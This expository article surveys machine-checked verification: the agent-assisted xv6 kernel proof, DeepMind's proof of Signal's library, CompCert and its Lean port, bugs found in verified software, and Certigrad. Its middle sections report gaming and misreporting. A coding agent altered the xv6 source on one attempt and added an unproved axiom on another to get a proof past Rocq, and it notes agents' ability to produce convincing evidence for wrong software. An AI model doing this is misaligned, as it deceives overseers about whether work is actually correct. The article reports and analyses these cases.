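The theorem is about the exact bytes of the compiled kernel and the initial disk image, so the compiler, assembler and linker are outside the trusted computing base. If the compiler had produced a wrong instruction that affected the result, that instruction would be among those bytes and the proof would fail. Unlike the seL4 proofs, the xv6 proof does not require a definition of what a C program means.

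It does need to explain everything the compiler did. For example, xv6 keeps its processes in a table whose entries are 360 bytes long. To find the position of an entry, the C code divides its distance from the start of the table by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler, GCC, avoids it. It first divides by 8, by shifting the bits three places. It then has to divide by 45, which it does by multiplying by a number M chosen so that

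45 × M = 1 (mod 2⁶⁴)

On a machine with 8-bit numbers, which wrap round at 256, M would be 165, because 45 × 165 = 7,425 = 29 × 256 + 1. To divide 90 by 45, the machine would multiply 90 by 165 to get 14,850, then keep the remainder after dividing by 256, which is 2. The same calculation for 91 gives 167, because the method works only for exact multiples of 45. The proof must therefore show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

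A theorem about bytes also makes it easier to check that a machine has the right copy, because an operator can compare the installed file directly with the verified one without having to trust whoever compiled it. However, even a small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the file and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider it impractical to repair the proofs by hand after each compilation, but the agents could do it with little help.

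### Reasoning about one core at a time

Two cores that each execute ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways. With eight cores, devices and interrupts, there are too many possible orders to examine one by one. Concurrent separation logic avoids examining them by tracking which code owns which memory. The statement a ↦ v means that address a contains v and that no other core may read or write it. A proof about code that owns a then doesn't have to account for the other cores when dealing with a.

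Suppose two cores both run `count++`, which adds one to a shared counter. Each core loads the value, adds one and stores the result. If both load 5 before either stores, both store 6, and one of the increments is lost. A lock prevents this. The lock is a word of memory at address l that contains 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. In a simplified version that ignores the write buffers, the following invariant holds at every moment:

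∃v. l ↦ v ∗ ((v = 0 ∗ P) ∨ v = 1)

P stands for ownership of `count`, and the star means "and separately". The invariant includes P while the lock is free, and when a core holds the lock, that core has P instead.

A core takes the lock with an indivisible instruction that writes 1 to l and returns the old value. If the old value was 0, the core receives P. Otherwise it tries again. Two cores cannot both get 0, because the first core's instruction sets l to 1. The core with P can then load, add and store, and the proof goes through these instructions in order as if no other core were running. When the core writes 0 to release the lock, it gives P back. If the programmer had forgotten the lock, the proof would fail at the load, because the code would not own the address.

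A processor never finishes running, so a proof about one function must account for what runs after the function returns. Each function's specification therefore has the form "this is safe to run, provided that whatever comes after it is safe", and the function's caller must prove that what comes after is safe. Together, these proofs cover the endless run of the whole kernel. A final theorem converts the result into a statement about the hardware model that does not mention ownership.

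### The bugs in xv6

The project found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that could crash the kernel. In one, xv6 did not check whether a directory had been deleted before following its `..` entry or creating new files in it. A program can go on using a directory after another program has deleted it. The directory's `..` entry identifies its parent by number. If the parent is deleted too, the kernel may reuse that number for an unrelated file, so following `..` could lead to the wrong place.

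The proof got stuck here because the function that looks up a file by number needs a guarantee that the number still refers to the same file, and the calling code couldn't provide one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich traced the failure to the missing checks, which could cause several problems, including a kernel crash.

### What the people did and what the agents did

Many instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked in parallel. Each had its own copy of the project, edited the proofs, ran Rocq to check them and merged its changes with the others'. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the method and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

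The agents were good at proving a clearly stated claim but poor at choosing useful abstractions. When they first worked on the file system, they described every function in terms of the raw bytes on the disk. The specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. The agents finished only after the researchers made them introduce abstractions for file records, directories and directory trees. People also had to work out which code should own which shared data. On several large tasks, an agent kept adding cases and intermediate results without getting closer to a proof.

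A more worrying failure involved file creation. To create a file, xv6 marks a free record on the disk as taken, releases the disk block and then looks the record up again. The proof must show that no other program can interfere in between. An agent could not prove this, and on one attempt it changed the xv6 source code so that the kernel kept hold of the block. The researchers caught the change because the agent had no permission to publish to the official xv6 repository. On another attempt, the agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. The researchers' automatic report of every axiom behind the main theorem revealed the addition. The claim was unprovable because of a bug in another function, which the agent had not noticed.

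Rocq could have accepted the result in either case. The first change would have produced a proof about a different program, and the second a theorem that depended on an axiom, which is a claim assumed without proof. If an axiom is false, it may be possible to prove anything from it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what xv6 may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 on QEMU to confirm that it responds to commands, but this cannot rule out a freeze under rare conditions. The specifications require cores to acquire certain locks in a fixed order, which in practice prevents one common kind of deadlock. A general guarantee of progress would require further proofs.

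The theorem also doesn't establish non-interference, which the seL4 team proved for some processors, so it doesn't rule out leaks between programs. The memory allocator's specification lets any request fail after startup. Program A could therefore signal a secret bit to program B by using up the free memory or leaving some, much as a scheduler could signal one through its choice of thread.

The larger obstacle for AI systems is the size of Linux. At the same ratio of proof to code, its whole source tree would need about 7.5 billion lines of proof. Checking even a fraction of that could be a problem, because the proof checker has to process every line, even if no person reads it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich constantly monitored checking times because slow proofs delayed all further work.

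### Earlier language-model proofs about seL4

Researchers had previously tested language models on seL4 mostly one theorem at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters, small enough to run locally, as part of a system called AutoReal. It proved 51.67 per cent of seL4's theorems, compared with 27.06 per cent for earlier attempts. It also proved 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems from three security projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle work.

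In these tests, people had already written the definitions and the statements to prove. They had also divided the project into manageable theorems, which is much of the work in a large proof. The xv6 agents also had to help produce these intermediate statements, and every proof the main theorem depended on had to succeed. A single unproved step can leave the main theorem open, so a model that proves half of seL4's theorems does not provide half of the kernel's guarantee, though it could still save its users a good deal of time.

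The two results do not measure how much language models have improved. Zhang and colleagues tested a small model on a fixed set of theorems, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed many agents for over three months and stepped in when the agents got stuck.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal's library

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proof is several times longer than the one for xv6. WhatsApp and Google Messages also use Signal's encryption protocol. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the DeepMind team verified a version of the library compiled for 64-bit Arm processors. The theorem therefore does not depend on the compiler.

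The team calls its method AlphaProof Code. The proof is in Lean and has two main parts. About 1.2 million lines cover the mathematics of the protocol, and another 5.3 million connect the protocol to the program by showing that the machine instructions do what the specification requires.

The protocol has to protect messages even if someone briefly gains access to a phone. It does this partly by using a new key for each message. A simplified version would compute each key from the one before, using a function that is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse:

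k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on.

A thief who copies k₃ cannot work back to k₂, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute k₄, so the two phones also periodically exchange fresh secrets and mix them into the keys, which shuts out a thief who no longer has access. The DeepMind proofs cover this mechanism and the first exchange of keys between two users, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. The proven properties include confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain kinds of compromise.

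The proofs assume that the low-level cryptographic routines work. If the function H had a programming error, the theorem would still be true, but it might not apply to the actual program. Libnanews reports about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that a user has to trust. They include a description of how Linux treats a running program, but an attacker who controls the kernel could read the keys straight from memory. The xv6 theorem doesn't have this gap for its small programs, because it also covers the kernel they run on.

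The work took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that people and AI models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and that human experts reviewed every specification. Agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote the proofs, audited the result and marked about one per cent of the code base for a person to check. DeepMind's researchers claim that nobody had previously verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol by any method.

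Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*, which draws on a report in Wired, adds that the team benefited from earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation. DeepMind has not disclosed the cost, so the four weeks only partly show what a similar project would require. The proof also leaves out most of the Signal app, and an app with a correct encryption library could still copy each message to an attacker before encrypting it.

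Unlike the xv6 project, the Signal project found no new vulnerabilities in the code it covered, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*. That is less surprising because the library had already undergone some verification.

Tom's Hardware quotes DeepMind's researchers as saying that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". They expect choosing what to prove to become the hard part as proofs take less work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had a similar experience with xv6, where the agents handled the detailed proofs and the people spent their time on the structure and the intermediate specifications.

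### Reviewing a theorem whose proof nobody reads

If a proof checker has no bugs, any proof it accepts establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms, no matter how long the proof is or who wrote it. A reviewer can therefore skip the proof. Reading all 6.5 million lines of the Signal proof at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take more than seven months. Spending a full minute on each of the 26,000 trusted lines would take about eleven working weeks.

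These lines need careful reading because a small error in a definition can make a theorem worthless. The promise about xv6's console has the form

if the input follows the rules, the output is legal.

If the function that checks the input mistakenly rejected everything, the condition would never be met. The promise would then hold whatever the kernel printed, and Rocq would accept a proof of it. A reviewer can look for this kind of error by trying the definitions on simple cases. The function should accept `echo foo` as input, and the definition of legal output should reject `bar` as the reply.

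The intermediate specifications can contain similar mistakes. In separation logic, a specification might require its caller to own the same memory twice. No caller can do that, so any claim about the function becomes provable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich rely on the final theorem to catch such errors. To prove it, the agents had to start from the actual bytes of the kernel and the disk and show that the invariants initially hold for them. An impossible requirement in an intermediate specification would block this proof. The reviewer can therefore concentrate on the statement of the final theorem, the hardware model and the list of axioms, and leave most of the agent-written specifications to Rocq.

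DeepMind tested its specifications by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. According to ETV Bharat, the system produced a machine-checked proof in both cases that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, because an agent can fail for many other reasons. The proofs also show that the specifications were not so weak that any program would meet them. But the two bugs test only the properties they violate, so the specifications might still miss other kinds of flaws.

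Checking a proof in a second proof checker offers some protection against errors in the first, because the two probably don't share the same mistake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof from Rocq to Lean, and *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes agents doing the same for a verified C compiler in six weeks. However, a faithful translation carries over any error in the theorem's statement, and translation can also add errors. For example, there was a bug in Sail's Lean translator, the tool that supplies the hardware model.

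The agents also need to be prevented from changing the statement they are trying to prove, as the episode with the added axiom shows. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) proposes a system in which agents cannot alter the specifications, and which accepts a result only with a certificate that a separate program can check. The paper warns that agents can easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software. It also acknowledges as a weakness that the code protecting the specifications is ordinary, unproved software. Xataka reports that Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the DeepMind researchers, objects to letting AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to taking an exam one has written oneself.

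People can review a specification only if they know what the program is supposed to do. Signal has published descriptions of its protocol, and xv6 follows well-known Unix conventions. For many operations in a learning library, however, the code is the fullest description. If an agent derived a specification from that code, it could copy a bug into the specification and then prove that the buggy code meets it.

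## CompCert, and the bugs found in verified software

The seL4 and xv6 proofs deal with the compiler by examining one compiled kernel at a time, and much of that work must be redone when the code changes. The alternative is to prove the compiler correct once, so the proof covers every program it compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute INRIA developed in Rocq, then called Coq.

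### What CompCert guarantees

In the 2009 paper on the compiler, Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the theorem in terms of behaviours. A program's behaviour is what an outside observer can see of it, namely its inputs and outputs and whether it finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong. Going wrong means doing something that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. For a source program S and a compiled program C, the theorem is:

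if the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S.

The first condition lets the compiler refuse a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that refused every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. The second condition excludes programs with undefined behaviour. If a loop in S writes one element past the end of an array, the theorem does not limit what the compiled program does from that point on. CompCert therefore doesn't repair memory errors in the source.

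The theorem allows C to have fewer behaviours than S, because the C language often permits several behaviours for one program. In `f() + g()`, the C standard lets the compiler call either function first. If f prints A and g prints B, both AB and BA are correct outputs, and the compiler may choose either. The compiled program is therefore a refinement of the source.

### Proving that 2 + 3 can become 5

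The 2009 version of CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behaviour, and together these proofs show that the whole chain preserves it.

One common kind of pass is constant folding, which does arithmetic during compilation when the numbers are already known. Suppose the program is

1: `x = 2 + 3`

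2: `print x`

and the pass changes line 1 to `x = 5`. At any moment, the state of either program consists of its current line, the values of its variables and the contents of memory. The proof starts from a relation between a state s of the original program and a state t of the new one, written s ~ t. Here, s ~ t means that the line, the variables and the memory are the same in both. The proof then has to establish:

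if s ~ t, and the original can step from s to s′ with output e, then the new program can step from t to t′ with the same output e, and s′ ~ t′.

At line 1, the original program adds 2 and 3 and stores 5 in x, while the new program stores 5 directly. Both are now at line 2 with x equal to 5, so the relation still holds. Both then print 5. Since the programs start in related states, repeating this argument, which Leroy calls a simulation, for each step shows that their outputs match however long they run.

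The real proof has to cover every pair of constants, so the compiler must add numbers exactly as the processor would. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2,000,000,000 + 2,000,000,000 wraps around to −294,967,296. If the pass replaced the sum with anything else, the proof would fail.

A more advanced pass also replaces `a + 3` with 5 after inferring that `a` must be 2. The relation must then also require that everything the compiler has inferred about the variables at this line is true in state `s`. If another branch could reach the same line with `a` equal to 7, that requirement would fail, and the proof would succeed only if the compiler treated `a` as unknown there.

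The seL4 proofs work in the opposite direction from CompCert's, matching each step of the code with a step that the specification allows. CompCert's proofs can start from the source because the compiled program is deterministic. It has only one behaviour for given inputs, so a proof that it behaves as the source does also rules out any other behaviour.

Some passes are hard to prove correct this way. Register allocation fits a program's many variables into the processor's few registers, and two variables that are needed at the same time must not share one. Finding a good arrangement takes a complicated search. Leroy left the search unproved and proved a small checker that rejects any arrangement where two such variables share a register. This is translation validation with a proved checker. A bug in the search can stop a compilation, but it cannot make the compiler generate wrong code.

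The first version of CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about three person-years. About 14 per cent of the lines are the compiler, 10 per cent define the languages, and 76 per cent are proof. That is between five and six lines of proof per line of compiler, compared with 23 for seL4. The ratio is lower partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Coq's own language, so the proofs could reason about its code directly.

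Several parts of CompCert remained unproved, including the parser, assembler and linker. A bug or deliberate backdoor in the compiler used to build CompCert could also undo the guarantee. Leroy thought the most delicate assumption was that the formal definitions of C and the processor's instructions were correct.

### Moving CompCert to Lean in six weeks

CompCert has grown since then. The parts of version 3.17 that *CompCert4Lean* covers contain 149,038 lines of Rocq. One person directed AI agents running on OpenAI's models to translate those parts into Lean, and the agents proved 4,908 recorded claims. Of the 1,071 messages the person sent to the agents, 951 were about organising the work and only three suggested a technical solution.

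The main danger was that the agents would mistranslate a theorem and then prove the wrong one. The agents therefore translated all the definitions and theorem statements before attempting most of the proofs, and other agents compared the translations with the Rocq originals. The first audit found 1,091 statements that had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. The project had still appeared to compile because its main file did not load any of the translated modules. After 11 broad rounds of review, the team froze the statements so that agents working on proofs could not weaken them. Review and repair used about 59 per cent of the recorded tokens.

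To justify a change, an agent that was stuck on a proof had to show that the statement was false by finding a counterexample that Lean could check. In one case, the translated code converted the number 1.0 from 32-bit to 64-bit floating point and then to a whole number, and the result was 0 instead of 1. The agents proved that the affected statements were false and then corrected the conversion.

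The researchers also compared the two compilers directly. For 18,807 test programs at the higher optimisation setting, the intermediate code was identical after each of nine stages. To check that the comparison could detect errors, they deliberately broke several of the Lean passes, and it detected every broken pass.

These tests exercise the compiler but not the Lean definition of what C programs mean. *CompCert4Lean* acknowledges that a rule making too many programs undefined would not change any test result. Such a rule would weaken the theorem, which does not cover undefined programs. The reviews are the main protection against this, and they were incomplete. In the last round, 25 of the 166 units lacked an accepted result, and the person in charge waived some of the remaining checks.

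### Why CompCert cannot compile PyTorch

CompCert can compile large programs. The Lean version compiled SQLite, a database engine with 232,586 lines of code, without changes. SQLite is written in C, but the native part of PyTorch is largely C++, and its GPU kernels are in languages such as Triton and Nvidia's CUDA. CompCert accepts none of these languages. To extend the theorem to C++, researchers would first need to formally define a much larger language, then write new proofs for the passes that translate its extra features.

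Supporting GPUs would require more fundamental changes. CompCert generates code for ordinary processors, and none of its existing passes produces GPU instructions. Its theorem concerns a program that runs one step at a time, while a GPU kernel runs thousands of threads at once. Leroy listed shared-memory concurrency as future work. Compilers for computation graphs, such as XLA, rewrite whole tensor operations and need their own proofs.

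CompCert's treatment of floating point would also rule out many of the optimisations that learning libraries rely on. Its theorem is about the exact bits the machine produces. Regrouping a sum of 4,096 products can change those bits, so the compiler may not do it, though it may treat `2 * x` and `x + x` as equal because they round to the same result.

The code CompCert produces is slower even on ordinary processors. In 2009, Leroy measured it as 12 per cent slower than code from the standard compiler, GCC, at its second optimisation level. In the 2026 tests, programs compiled with a recent version of GCC took about 20 per cent less time than those compiled with CompCert, and a particle-transport program took less than half the time. Agents can now add some of the missing optimisations together with their proofs. An agent working on the Lean version for 24 hours produced a compiler whose programs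 took 11.7 per cent less time than the original CompCert's, but were still slower than GCC's.

### Random tests of C compilers

Testing can show whether a verified compiler has fewer bugs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the researchers built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

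This works only if the program has a single correct output. If a random program added 1 to the largest signed integer, which the C standard leaves undefined, its output could differ between two correct compilers. Yang and colleagues therefore designed Csmith to avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour.

Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and also silently produced wrong code. Xiao adds, in slides with the same title as the paper, that 25 of the bugs received P1 priority, the most urgent level.

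CompCert was among the compilers that failed, but its bugs were in different places. The researchers found no errors in its middle end, the optimising passes between the part that reads the source and the part that writes machine instructions, though they did find middle-end errors in the other compilers. They call this result "striking" in a passage quoted by the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its unproved front end. The researchers also found that its formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a number too large to fit. By early 2011, after the developers had fixed the known bugs, testing the development version for about six years of processor time had turned up no more wrong code.

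At the time of the study, Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, among other features, according to a summary in *Paper Reading* (jifengwu2k, 2022). The result was therefore good evidence about CompCert's integer optimisations but no evidence about floating point, which matters most for AI.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A similar pattern appeared in software that runs across several machines. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three projects that developers had used to build verified services such as databases that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The hard part of such a service is the protocol, the rules that keep the servers in agreement when messages arrive late or a machine fails.

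The study found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave clients wrong results, and some invalidated the guarantees the proofs were supposed to provide. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Faria's (2017) mailing-list post, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the shim layer, which is the unproved code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk.

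MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives an example of a specification that is too weak. A client sends a request, gets no reply and sends it again. If the specification does not require the service to carry out each request at most once, an implementation could satisfy it and still make the same bank transfer twice.

The shim layer can fail even when the proof and the specification are both right. The proof might depend on the shim either delivering a whole message or losing it. If the shim sometimes delivers half a message, the protocol is running under conditions that the proof doesn't cover.

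### The dispute over libcrux

A dispute in 2026 concerned libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. Parts of it have proofs in F*, a verification language that relies on an SMT solver. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on two machines with Arm processors.

The cause was one small routine. Some Arm processors have an instruction that combines two numbers with XOR, which gives 1 wherever their bits differ, and then rotates the result. On processors without it, libcrux used an unproved fallback that built the rotation out of two shifts. Miggo, a security company, traced the error to one shift, which received b instead of a XOR b. A simplified example with 8-bit numbers and a rotation of four places shows the effect:

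a = 00001111, b = 00110011, a XOR b = 00111100

correct result: 11000000 + 00000011 = 11000011

with the error: 00110000 + 00000011 = 00110011

The routine was part of SHA-3, a hash function that the library's newer algorithms depend on. According to the security advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the error led to wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures until version 0.0.4 fixed it.

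In February, Symbolic Software, a firm that audits cryptographic code, criticized Cryspen over the episode in *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). The firm objected that Cryspen had advertised "the highest level of assurance" and then fixed the bug without announcing it, leaving an outsider to file the advisory. The post also describes other bugs in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a proved decryption routine correctly reported an error when a message was corrupt, but the unproved code that called it crashed the program. In another, a 32-bit message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages and reuse values that must never repeat. The code's check for this could never trigger, because it compared the counter with a number too large for the counter to reach.

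Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen. He accepted responsibility for the faulty fallback, which had not run on the newer Arm machines where he tested the code. He also acknowledged a bug in an unproved wrapper, but argued that users of verified software should expect bugs in such code, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He wrote that Libcrux was a pre-release library and that its documentation listed which modules had proofs. He said Cryspen was revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely, and asked reviewers to be patient while it investigated their reports.

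Symbolic Software answered with three errors in the verified part. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) uses "CE Labs" for Cryspen. The clearest error was in the specification of ML-KEM, an algorithm with which two parties agree on a secret key. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand a stored value x, the program should compute

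(3,329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

The added term is half the divisor, so the division rounds to the nearest whole number. The specification instead added 1,664, which is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. With d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gave 832 instead of 0. The second error was a step missing from the encryption specification. The third was a false lemma that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit.

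In all three cases the running code was correct, so a proof that it matched the faulty specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed the modules as verified. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen rechecks all the proofs before accepting any change. But Symbolic Software found no automatic process in the repository that turned on the checks for the slow proofs, including the one with the false lemma.

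If that account is right, Bhargavan's statement about verified code is true only in a narrow sense. The three errors did not make libcrux compute anything wrong, but some of the code that Cryspen called verified had no checked proof. That is a failure of project management more than of formal verification, but it would still have misled users who relied on the documentation.

The two sides also disagree about conduct. Symbolic Software (2026) says its first report was professional and made in good faith. The firm says Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, accused it of bad faith and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them days later. In March, Symbolic Software raised its count to 16 bugs across Cryspen's projects, including one that made a function reject three-quarters of valid signatures.

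Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software released a paper alongside the first findings in February and later expanded it. The expanded version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) covers 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, which Kobeissi calls vulnerabilities. Nine were in unproved code, and one of those caused real decryption failures in Signal's messaging protocol. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and how consistently they run those proofs.

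### Proved code and the code around it

None of these sources describes a wrong result from code with a complete, checked proof against a correct specification. Such a proof roughly means that wrong results can't occur, so finding none mainly suggests that the proof checkers and other tools were reliable, apart from the tool bugs in Fonseca's study. It does not show how many bugs the proofs prevented, because none of the studies compares versions of the same software with and without proofs.

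HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan also helped to write, gives a rough idea of how concentrated the remaining bugs can be. It contains about 135,000 lines of code generated from verified F*, plus 1,800 lines of unproved C support code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the support code, which is little more than one per cent of the library. This is the developers' own account, but it supports Bhargavan's argument that proofs let reviewers focus on a much smaller area.

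Interfaces between proved and unproved code need particular attention because the code on each side can be correct and still fail when combined. CompCert and GCC have different conventions for passing certain data structures between functions. In 35 of the tests for *CompCert4Lean*, a function compiled by GCC read its input from places where the calling code, compiled by CompCert, had not put it. The programs worked when the same compiler was used for both.

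A learning library would have many such boundaries between verified and unverified code. A proof about PyTorch's matrix multiplication for one GPU would not cover a fallback for another. Tests run only on the first GPU would also miss the fallback's bugs, just as Bhargavan's tests missed bugs in fallback code.

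## Certigrad and TorchLean, learning libraries written together with their proofs

Leroy developed CompCert and its proof together, writing both in the language of the proof assistant that checks them. Since 2017, researchers have built small learning libraries the same way. They have concentrated on gradients, the numbers that training software uses to decide how to change each of a model's weights. A wrong gradient rarely causes a crash, so when the model trains poorly as a result, developers may blame the data or the design of the network.

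### How a library computes a gradient

A gradient measures how strongly a small change in an input affects the output. Learning libraries compute it by automatic differentiation. For f(x) = (3x)² at x = 2, the library first runs two steps forward:

u = 3x = 6

y = u² = 36

It keeps the value 6 and then works back from the output. The derivative of u² is 2u, here 12, and the derivative of 3x is 3. The backward pass starts with 1 and multiplies by each in turn:

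1 × 12 × 3 = 36

So raising x from 2 to 2.001 raises y by about 0.036. (It is a coincidence that f(2) is also 36. At x = 3 the value is 81 and the gradient is 54.)

Each operation needs only its own rule, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the weights. If a programmer gave the squaring step the rule u instead of 2u, the pass would return 18. Training would still move x in the right direction, but only half as far, with no visible sign of the error.

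The software that combines the rules can also be wrong. When a computation uses a value twice, the library must add the gradient contributions from both uses. In x · x at x = 2, each factor contributes 2, so the gradient is 4. A library that overwrote the first contribution with the second would return 2.

### What a proof about the backward pass has to show

A function with several inputs and outputs has a table of derivatives, called the Jacobian, with one entry for each pair of output and input. Suppose a computation graph G has the Jacobian J at the input x, and v gives a weight to each output. The backward pass is correct if

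backward(G, x, v) = Jᵀv

for every x and v, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. In the example, J is the single number 36 and v is 1.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the rule for each operation matches that operation's true derivative. The second is a general argument, made one graph node at a time, that combining correct rules gives a correct result. A new model needs no new proof if it uses only operations whose rules have been proved correct.

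This works only where a derivative exists. ReLU, one of the most common functions in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so it has no derivative at 0. Libraries usually use 0 as the derivative there, which can give a wrong gradient even for a smooth function. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is always 1, but at x = 0 the backward pass uses 0 for both terms and returns 0.

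A theorem can exclude such points or record the library's choice as a convention. Excluding them can leave out cases that occur in practice. A real number picked at random is almost never exactly 0, but programs reach 0 more often. For example, if a layer has no constant term, an all-black image (every pixel 0) gives every ReLU applied to the layer's output an input of exactly 0.

### Certigrad and gradients from random samples

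Selsam, Liang and Dill presented Certigrad in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017). They describe it as the first use of machine-checked proof in building a machine-learning system. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2015 open letter on research priorities, helped fund the work. To show how hard bugs in learning libraries can be to diagnose, Selsam and colleagues cite a model in Theano, an older library, whose training kept going wrong halfway through. Its developers decided that the library probably had a bug only after several experiments and comparisons with other systems, and they had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

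Certigrad works with stochastic computation graphs, in which some nodes draw random numbers. Suppose a node draws z from a bell curve with centre θ and variance 1, and the cost is z². The average cost is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ, or 6 when θ is 3. In larger models the library usually cannot compute such averages exactly, so it estimates the gradient from samples. It can write z as θ + ε, where ε is a random number centred on 0, and differentiate (θ + ε)² to get

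2(θ + ε).

At θ = 3, a draw of ε = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of −1 gives 4. Neither equals the true gradient of 6, but the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible draws is exactly 6.

Certigrad's main theorem is that, for every graph that meets certain conditions,

average of the sampled gradients = gradient of the average cost.

This would be hard to establish by testing, because if a bug moved the average from 6 to 5.9, a developer would need thousands of samples to tell the error from random variation.

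The conditions require, among other things, that every node has a unique identifier, that the necessary derivatives exist for every possible random draw, and that the averages are finite. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for a given model, and it succeeded for the model they trained.

### How failed proofs exposed bugs

The paper demonstrates the method on the function log(1 + eˣ), known as softplus. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ). Lean works out the true derivative and leaves the programmer to prove

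1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

At x = 0 both sides are 0.5, so a test at that point would pass. At x = 2 the left-hand side is about 0.12 and the right-hand side is about 0.88, so the claim is false and cannot be proved, but the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

The researchers built Certigrad's backward pass partly by starting with a placeholder that always returned 0 and using the unproved goals to work out what the code should do. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results and handles many weights at once. The faster version was short but contained two mistakes, which they found when they tried to prove it equivalent to the slow version. The proof also exposed gaps in the specification. For example, the first draft allowed two nodes to share an identifier, which makes the theorem false.

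Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate similar ones, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They started from a simple version of the model and applied two proved transformations that make its sampled gradients less noisy. The loss fell at the same rate as in TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took 7 per cent longer than in TensorFlow on two processor cores. The proofs do not slow training, because Lean checks them during development. Proving the library correct added substantially to the work of writing it, although the researchers found the work less mentally demanding overall.

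### What Certigrad took on trust

Most of the training time goes on matrix multiplication, which Certigrad does by calling Eigen, an optimised but unverified C++ library. Much of Certigrad's speed comes from Eigen. If an Eigen routine returned a wrong product, the gradients would be wrong despite the theorem.

The theorem is also about real numbers, while the running program uses floating point. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution technically invalidates the specification, but they regard rounding as a separate, well-understood kind of error that other methods could address.

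They also assumed the standard facts about real numbers, integrals and derivatives as axioms instead of proving them, and took for granted that the basic random-number routines match their mathematical descriptions. One missing condition can make such an axiom false. If x/x = 1 held for every x, including 0, then

0 = 0 · 1 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1.

In the first draft of Certigrad, the researchers deliberately left conditions out of the axioms to make the work easier. They later restored the conditions and repaired the proofs. This added two requirements to the theorem, but the program did not have to change.

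### TorchLean's single graph

TorchLean covers much more of what a learning library does than Certigrad. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface modelled on PyTorch's, with layers, optimisers, data loaders and training loops, all written in Lean 4. The main visible difference from PyTorch is that a tensor's shape is part of its type.

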